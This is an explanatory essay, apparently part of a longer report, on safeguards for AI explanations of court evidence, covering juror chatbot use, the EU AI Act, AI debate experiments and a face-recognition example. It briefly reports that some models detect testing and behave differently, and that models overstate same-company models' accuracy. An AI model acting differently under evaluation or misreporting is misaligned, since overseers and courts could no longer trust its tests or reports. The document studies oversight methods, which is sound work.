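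US judges routinely tell jurors not to research the case, and asking a chatbot at home breaks that instruction just as using a search engine does. In England and Wales, the Juries Act makes it an offence for jurors to research their case intentionally during the trial, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The Act lists "asking a question" as one way of seeking information, so asking a chatbot about the case can be a crime. But a juror who asks a chatbot to explain a confusing term from the day's testimony may think of it as paying attention rather than doing research.

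A juror who writes "I've decided he's guilty, but what does a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 mean?" could easily get an answer that commits the prosecutor's fallacy, and no lawyer would be there to mention the other 100 people who match.

If a US court learns of the misconduct, it can investigate only part of it. Rule 606(b) generally prevents jurors from testifying about their deliberations when a party challenges the verdict. An exception lets them testify that improper outside information reached the jury, but not how it affected anyone's vote, so the judge has to estimate how it would have affected a typical juror. A saved chat could help because it would show exactly what the juror read, including any slant in the question.

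### The EU's rule for judges' AI

The European Union regulates some of these tools before they reach a courtroom. Its AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. The category includes systems that others use on a judge's behalf and systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges' decisions but must not replace them.

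High-risk status brings duties that begin before any dispute. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. US evidence rules have no equivalent, because they apply when someone offers evidence in a particular case. But a system could meet every EU requirement and still write a misleading summary of an expert's report, so the parties would still need a chance to challenge the summary.

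These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus.

Some uses fall outside the high-risk category. The preamble excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments before publication. The Act also exempts systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks without posing a significant risk, and it gives indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory work. Many products both search files and explain what is in them. A tool that finds every mention of a false match rate might escape the high-risk rules, but one that explains to the judge what the rate proves should not.

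The category depends on what the system is for and who uses it. It covers tools for judges, but not ChatGPT when a party's expert uses it to draft a report or a juror asks it a question at home. A separate entry covers AI that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. General chatbots are harder to classify because their makers do not market them specifically for judging cases. Under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. Read literally, that could make a court responsible for ChatGPT's risk management and technical documentation if one of its judges pasted in an expert's report and asked what it proved.

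## Which safeguards work when one AI explains another?

Judges have considerable freedom to set conditions before an AI explanation reaches the factfinder. Seven possible safeguards address different failures and have different drawbacks. Researchers have run many experiments on AI debate and jury instructions, but some of the other safeguards are supported mostly by reasoning and a few real disputes.

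| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the model version, prompts and full logs | Slanted requests and answers that nobody can reproduce | Time to read the logs |
| An independent explainer open to both sides | Control by an interested party | Setting up and running a shared system |
| Tests with known answers and planted errors | Plausible explanations that are not faithful | Expert time and access to the explained system |
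| Links from each statement to its source | Invention, overstatement and lost qualifications | Time to open the links |
| Two AI explainers arguing opposite sides | One-sided persuasion | More material to read |
| A human expert who adopts the explanation | An account that nobody can cross-examine | The expert's fee |
| Instructions and comprehension questions for jurors | Overreliance and false understanding | Court time, and perhaps distrust of good evidence |

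### Disclosing the version, prompts and logs

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has been unusually open about consulting AI. One question in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) was whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not help much, so Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Both suggested it might be, though Bard's answer was more equivocal. The answers did not decide the case, but Newsom printed them, along with his prompts, in an appendix to a separate opinion.

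The appendix gave little indication of when Newsom had asked the trampoline question. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the decision came out. In March 2025 they put the question to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Gemini leaned towards no all ten times. This rerun can't show whether Newsom's original answers were typical, but it shows why readers need to know which model answered and when.

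Useful disclosure would cover the exact model version, the date, the settings, any hidden instructions, the files supplied, and every prompt and answer, including abandoned attempts. Suppose an explainer gives an answer that helps the prosecution 10% of the time. A lawyer who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.9^20). If the lawyer submitted only that answer, it would look just like a first attempt.

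Keeping these records is easy. Nielsen and colleagues used ChainForge, an open-source tool that sends a prompt to several models as many times as the user wants and saves the results in a time-stamped file. Reading the records takes more work, as with the 350 pages of ChatGPT logs in the Watson Grinding case.

Disclosure does not let anyone rerun a model that its maker has withdrawn. It may also lead jurors to trust an expert less merely for using AI. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, participants' confidence in an expert fell after they learned that the expert had used it. This reaction could hurt a careful expert as much as a careless one. The full logs are therefore more useful to the judge and the opposing expert, who can pick out any prompt that the jury needs to see.

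### An explainer that neither side controls

A party that runs its own explainer can choose the explainer's instructions and documents, and which answers the court sees. A shared explainer would take most of those choices away. A neutral expert could select a model whose maker has no stake in the case and give it documents that both sides have seen. Each side could then question the model and read all of the other side's exchanges with it. An open-weight model would suit this purpose because the court could keep a copy for an appeal, although the best commercial models are usually more capable.

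The evidence for using an explainer independent of the developer is indirect. Models can overstate the accuracy of other models from the same company, which is a good reason not to rely on the developer's own explainer. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that outsiders can uncover important facts but may not get full access.

An independent explainer can still make the same errors as the system it explains or the parties' tools. Jurors might also pay less attention to the content of its explanation because of its neutral status, as the 1991 experiment on neutral experts suggests. The judge could reduce this risk by not telling the jury who chose the explainer.

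### Tests with known answers and planted errors

Nobody can look up why face-recognition software gave the defendant a high score, but testers can partly make up for this by changing the evidence and checking how the results change. They could take 60 searches on images like the one in the case, edit out the man's beard in each image, and run the searches again to see whether the same man still comes first. The AI explaining the software would have to predict the results without seeing them.

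If the explainer predicted all 60 correctly, its error rate on such questions would probably be below about 5%, because an explainer with a 5% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The set should include many searches in which removing the beard changes the result. Otherwise, an explainer could score well by always predicting no change.

Planting errors in an explanation is a way to measure how well people or AI graders check it. Suppose a neutral expert adds 20 errors to a long draft, including some omissions, and a reviewer finds 16 of them, along with eight real errors. If the reviewer also caught 80% of the real errors, there were probably about ten, so about two remain. But a test with only 20 planted errors is imprecise. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 56%, which would leave about six real errors. The planted errors must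 also be as hard to find as real ones, and somebody has to remove them before anyone relies on the draft.

Even a small test can be useful, as the Superior Court of Québec's ten questions to its citation tool showed. But the test images must resemble the one in the case. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in the actual case. Testing requires access to the right version of the software and several days of an expert's time.

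### Links from each statement to its source

Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that goes further than ordinary citations in checking AI summaries of depositions. A language model first lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers. Another model compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as present, partly present or missing. It also checks whether each citation supports its sentence. In one example, a summary described a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited passage supported the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the tool marked the citation as insufficient.

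The list of missing facts could be the most valuable part, because an ordinary link only helps a reader check what the summary includes. The list could show a judge that a summary of the invented face-recognition report left out the size of the gallery. But a model also writes the list, and a fact missing from both the list and the summary will stay hidden. The demonstration on nine depositions does not show that lawyers catch more errors with the prototype. Nextpoint, a legal technology company that employs one of the researchers, supported the work.

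How a tool displays its answers also matters. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" meant, and looked for a common core in the 30 answers. Nielsen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a tool that highlights sentences with similar wording in similar positions. Readers can see where the answers agree, or switch to a view that highlights their differences. But Nielsen and colleagues warn that agreement does not make an answer correct, and cite evidence that consistent but wrong answers can make people doubt their own correct beliefs.

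Citations alone are weak protection against a persuasive explainer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), AI advisers argued about COVID-19 claims using reference sources and citations. Participants who began with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one, compared with 10% of the time when the adviser agreed with them.

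### Two AI explainers arguing opposite sides

A second explainer can point out what the first omitted. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. The method relies on the assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

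*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) provided strong early support for debate as a safeguard. Participants answered questions about science-fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. The AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. AI graders became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a single persuasive adviser argued for one answer.

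More recent experiments found smaller gains. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

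| Experiment | Correct answers with one AI adviser | Correct answers with two AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78%, compared with 60% for people with no help | 88%, compared with 60% for people with no help |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% before, 60% after | 63% before, 70% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% before, 49% after | 41% before, 58% after |

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because tossing a coin would have raised participants' accuracy from 41% to about 50%. Confidence was a useful signal, though. Among people who had read a debate and rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right.

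Group discussion did not make people more accurate. Among those who talked in groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, 63% were right before the discussion and 62% afterwards. Juries deliberate for much longer, but this result is a reason not to assume that jurors will correct one another.

Replacing the human with a weaker AI grader is risky. In the same research, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, though possibly by chance.

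Debate probably worked well in the story experiment because the debaters had the text and the participants did not. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat answering alone when the debaters had no extra information. In the face-match case, a debate between two explainers could help if it were about a long expert report that jurors had no time to read. If neither explainer knew why the software chose the defendant, each would be defending a guess, and jurors might choose the better-argued one.

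Rhetoric can also sway the person who decides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or repeated emphasis on information from the opening. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could identify the side using the trick, and they were less likely to believe it. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI model, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary debates.

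Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories may explain part of this gap, because that side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead reports an advantage for the second speaker in debates with an AI grader. A court could have both explainers write at the same time, but jurors would still have to read one account first.

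These results may also become outdated. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research comparing several ways for a weaker supervisor to check a stronger AI system. Debate worked best, but every method became less effective as the stronger system improved.

AI debate is probably most practical before trial, with an audience of experts who can check each claim and turn the good objections into questions for witnesses. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a reason to try directing people to the evidence, though it doesn't prove that doing so would make them more accurate.

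### A human expert who answers for the explanation

A court could require a human expert to adopt each of an AI explainer's statements under oath, because nobody can usefully cross-examine the AI itself. The expert would list what they had checked without the explainer's help and remove anything they could not support.

Cross-examination can help jurors if it exposes flaws in weak scientific evidence. *Individual versus group decision making* found that such questioning made mock jurors better at distinguishing weak evidence from strong, partly because it made their deliberations more productive. Some earlier experiments found no benefit, perhaps because they left out deliberation. The discussions after the AI debates may have failed because the groups had nothing as specific as these flaws to consider, although the discussions were also short.

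General warnings from an expert are less useful. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reviews research on experts who testify about eyewitness memory. In 10 of 12 studies from before 1995, such testimony made jurors more sceptical. It made them better at telling when a witness had seen the event under good conditions in only two of the eight studies that allowed a comparison. An expert who told jurors that "AI makes mistakes" could make them distrust a reliable match.

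This safeguard fails if the expert merely approves the explainer's text. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to check a language model's answers through online research. Some also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but this gave them no advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The participants were not experts, but an expert in image recognition interpreting an AI agent's logs could be in a similar position.

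### What jurors do with instructions

Research on inadmissible evidence gives little reason to expect a simple limiting instruction to work well. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably affected verdicts, and telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect.

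If jurors hear an AI explanation that the judge then excludes, it may help to strengthen the usual instruction to disregard it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested four additions to that instruction. Mock jurors received a reason to be suspicious of the evidence and a substantive reason to disregard it, then committed to disregarding it and advised future jurors. Together, these additions led to fewer convictions than the standard instruction.

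An instruction about an admitted face match is harder to get right, because jurors should still consider the match but give a weak one less weight than a strong one. Researchers who study eyewitness instructions call this ability sensitivity and distinguish it from general scepticism. New Jersey introduced detailed instructions on eyewitness evidence after a 2011 case, *State v. Henderson*. In *Henderson Instructions*, 468 adults watched a simulated trial. The instructions changed their views of the identification but not their verdicts, and made them sceptical of eyewitnesses in general. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, the instructions reduced convictions but did not help jurors separate weak evidence from strong. They took about 15 minutes to read in a mock trial of about 35 minutes, so their length alone may have alarmed jurors.

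Better instructions can help jurors distinguish strong eyewitness evidence from weak. *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* found that a rewritten version of the instruction made jurors more sensitive to how well the witness could have seen the event. In *Evaluating witness testimony*, a detailed direction that taught jurors about memory reduced guilty verdicts when the evidence was weak, bringing them into line with expert opinion, while a basic direction had no detectable effect on verdicts. Short instructions can also work. *Keep it simple* reports that part of the New Jersey instructions helped jurors discount a witness's confidence at trial, and that simple directives from an expert helped even more.

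The federal rules committee suggested a general warning that machine evidence is "subject to error", which looks more like the basic direction than the successful ones. Telling jurors that nobody had tested the software on night-time images would be more useful. In states that don't allow judges to comment on the evidence, an expert would have to make that point.

Comprehension questions could show whether jurors had understood the evidence. Before deliberations, the judge could ask each juror to write down, anonymously, roughly how many innocent people they would expect the search to match. If many got it wrong, the expert could explain again. There is little direct evidence on whether this would improve verdicts. The interviews about the bail score showed that a basic question is a weak test, so the questions should require jurors to work out what follows from the evidence. Lawyers might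 object that the judge, by asking the question, is telling jurors which fact matters most.

### The reversal test

An explainer's omissions are easier to see when it has to argue both sides. In a reversal test, an expert gives the same model the same documents in two new chats. One prompt asks for the strongest accurate account for the prosecution, and the other asks for the strongest accurate account for the defence. The expert lists the facts in each and compares them with the explanation meant for the jury. These results are invented:

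| Fact in the documents | Prosecution account | Defence account | Explanation for the jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false match rate was 1 in 10,000 | Included | Included | Included |
| The match greatly increases the odds against the defendant | Included | Omitted | Included |
| The police searched one million photographs | Omitted | Included | Omitted |
| Nobody tested the software on night-time images | Omitted | Included | Omitted |
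| The culprit's photograph may not be in the gallery | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

The explanation for the jury contains the same facts as the prosecution's account, even though its prompt may have been neutral. The expert can now add the two facts that only the defence account included. The last row shows the test's main weakness, since the model left the missing culprit out of both accounts. Only someone who had read the documents or already knew about the problem would notice that omission. Repeating each prompt several times would show whether an omission was a one-off, but not whether it was important.

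The closest experiment gives this test modest support. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question a language model, and half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides produced no clear overall gain. Those who did so were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, which matters most in a disputed case, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less well than the others' did.

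Those participants had to choose between two arguments, whereas an expert would use the accounts as a checklist. The expert should not give the match less weight just because one account is more convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, so one account may be more convincing because the model already favoured that side.

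### The face match, from disclosure to deliberation

Suppose the prosecution wants to use an AI explanation of the match in the search of one million photographs. The judge could combine the safeguards as follows:

1. **Disclosure.** Well before trial, the prosecution hands over the match report, the software version, the gallery size and the error tests, along with the explainer's complete logs.
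2. **Need.** The judge asks which parts require AI at all. A human expert can easily do the arithmetic on false matches, so the dispute may come down to why the software ranked the defendant first.
3. **Testing.** A neutral expert runs the software on night-time images of known people and repeats some searches with beards edited out. The explainer has to predict the results.
4. **Reversal.** Experts for both sides carry out the reversal test on an independent explainer. They may also read an AI debate to find questions they have missed.
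5. **Gatekeeping.** The judge removes every statement that has neither a source nor a relevant test behind it. "The score reflects the shape of his face" goes unless the tests support it.
6. **Testimony.** A human expert adopts what is left, shows jurors the source of each statement and answers the defence's questions.
7. **Instruction.** The judge gives a short, specific instruction, and jurors answer the comprehension question individually.
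8. **Deliberation.** Jurors who are still confused send the judge a written question. The lawyers discuss the answer before the jury receives it.

The jury might then hear something like this:

> The software ranked the defendant first among one million photographs. In tests on well-lit photographs, it wrongly matched about 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. At that rate, a search this large would match about 100 innocent people. The picture in this case was taken at night, and the software made more errors on such pictures. We do not know whether the culprit's photograph was among the one million. The match is still evidence against the defendant, and you should weigh it with the other evidence.

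The explanation includes the sentence about night-time errors because this example assumes that the neutral expert's tests found more errors at night. It leaves out why the software chose the defendant because nobody in the example has established the reason.

The last step matters because a confused juror may otherwise ask a chatbot at home. The National Law Review warns that such a juror may feel better informed after receiving false information. The court may then have trouble finding out which chatbot the juror used and what they asked.

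### Expense, delay and other objections

The whole procedure would cost too much for many cases, so a court could vary it according to what the explanation has to prove. Saving logs, linking statements to sources and running a reversal test might take a few hours, while testing the software could take days. An explanation that only restates an expert's report needs just the shorter checks. If it includes a claim about why the software chose the defendant, the software needs testing too. If nobody will pay for that testing, the judge can exclude the claim.

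Delay is a risk, as the Australian dispute over 7,600 AI-assisted summaries showed. Late disclosure was a large part of the problem there, though. An early deadline for disclosing AI explanations would give the other side time to check them, and the judge could exclude late ones.

Unequal resources are harder to deal with. Disclosure does little for a defendant who has nobody to read the logs, and a shared explainer helps only people who know what to ask it. The fairest arrangement would be for the party offering the explanation to pay for the tests, and for public funds to cover an expert for a poor criminal defendant. A civil litigant without money would still be at a disadvantage.

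Companies may refuse access because their software contains trade secrets. For the tests described here, an expert only has to run the software on chosen images and record the results, without reading the source code. The judge can restrict who sees those results. Some companies may still refuse access or withdraw the evidence, which public defenders have complained about. If a company allows only error tests, the judge could admit the match with its measured error rate and exclude any explanation of why the software reported it.

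A formal procedure could also give the explainer more authority than it deserves. The evidence on this is mixed, because mock jurors may defer to a court-appointed expert but distrust an expert who has used AI. The judge could keep the procedure from the jury and let jurors hear only the facts that passed it. But if the defence challenges the explanation, the prosecution will want to reply that the explainer passed 60 tests. Jurors could easily take that as proof that the match itself is right, although the tests measured only how well the explainer predicted the software's behaviour on other images.
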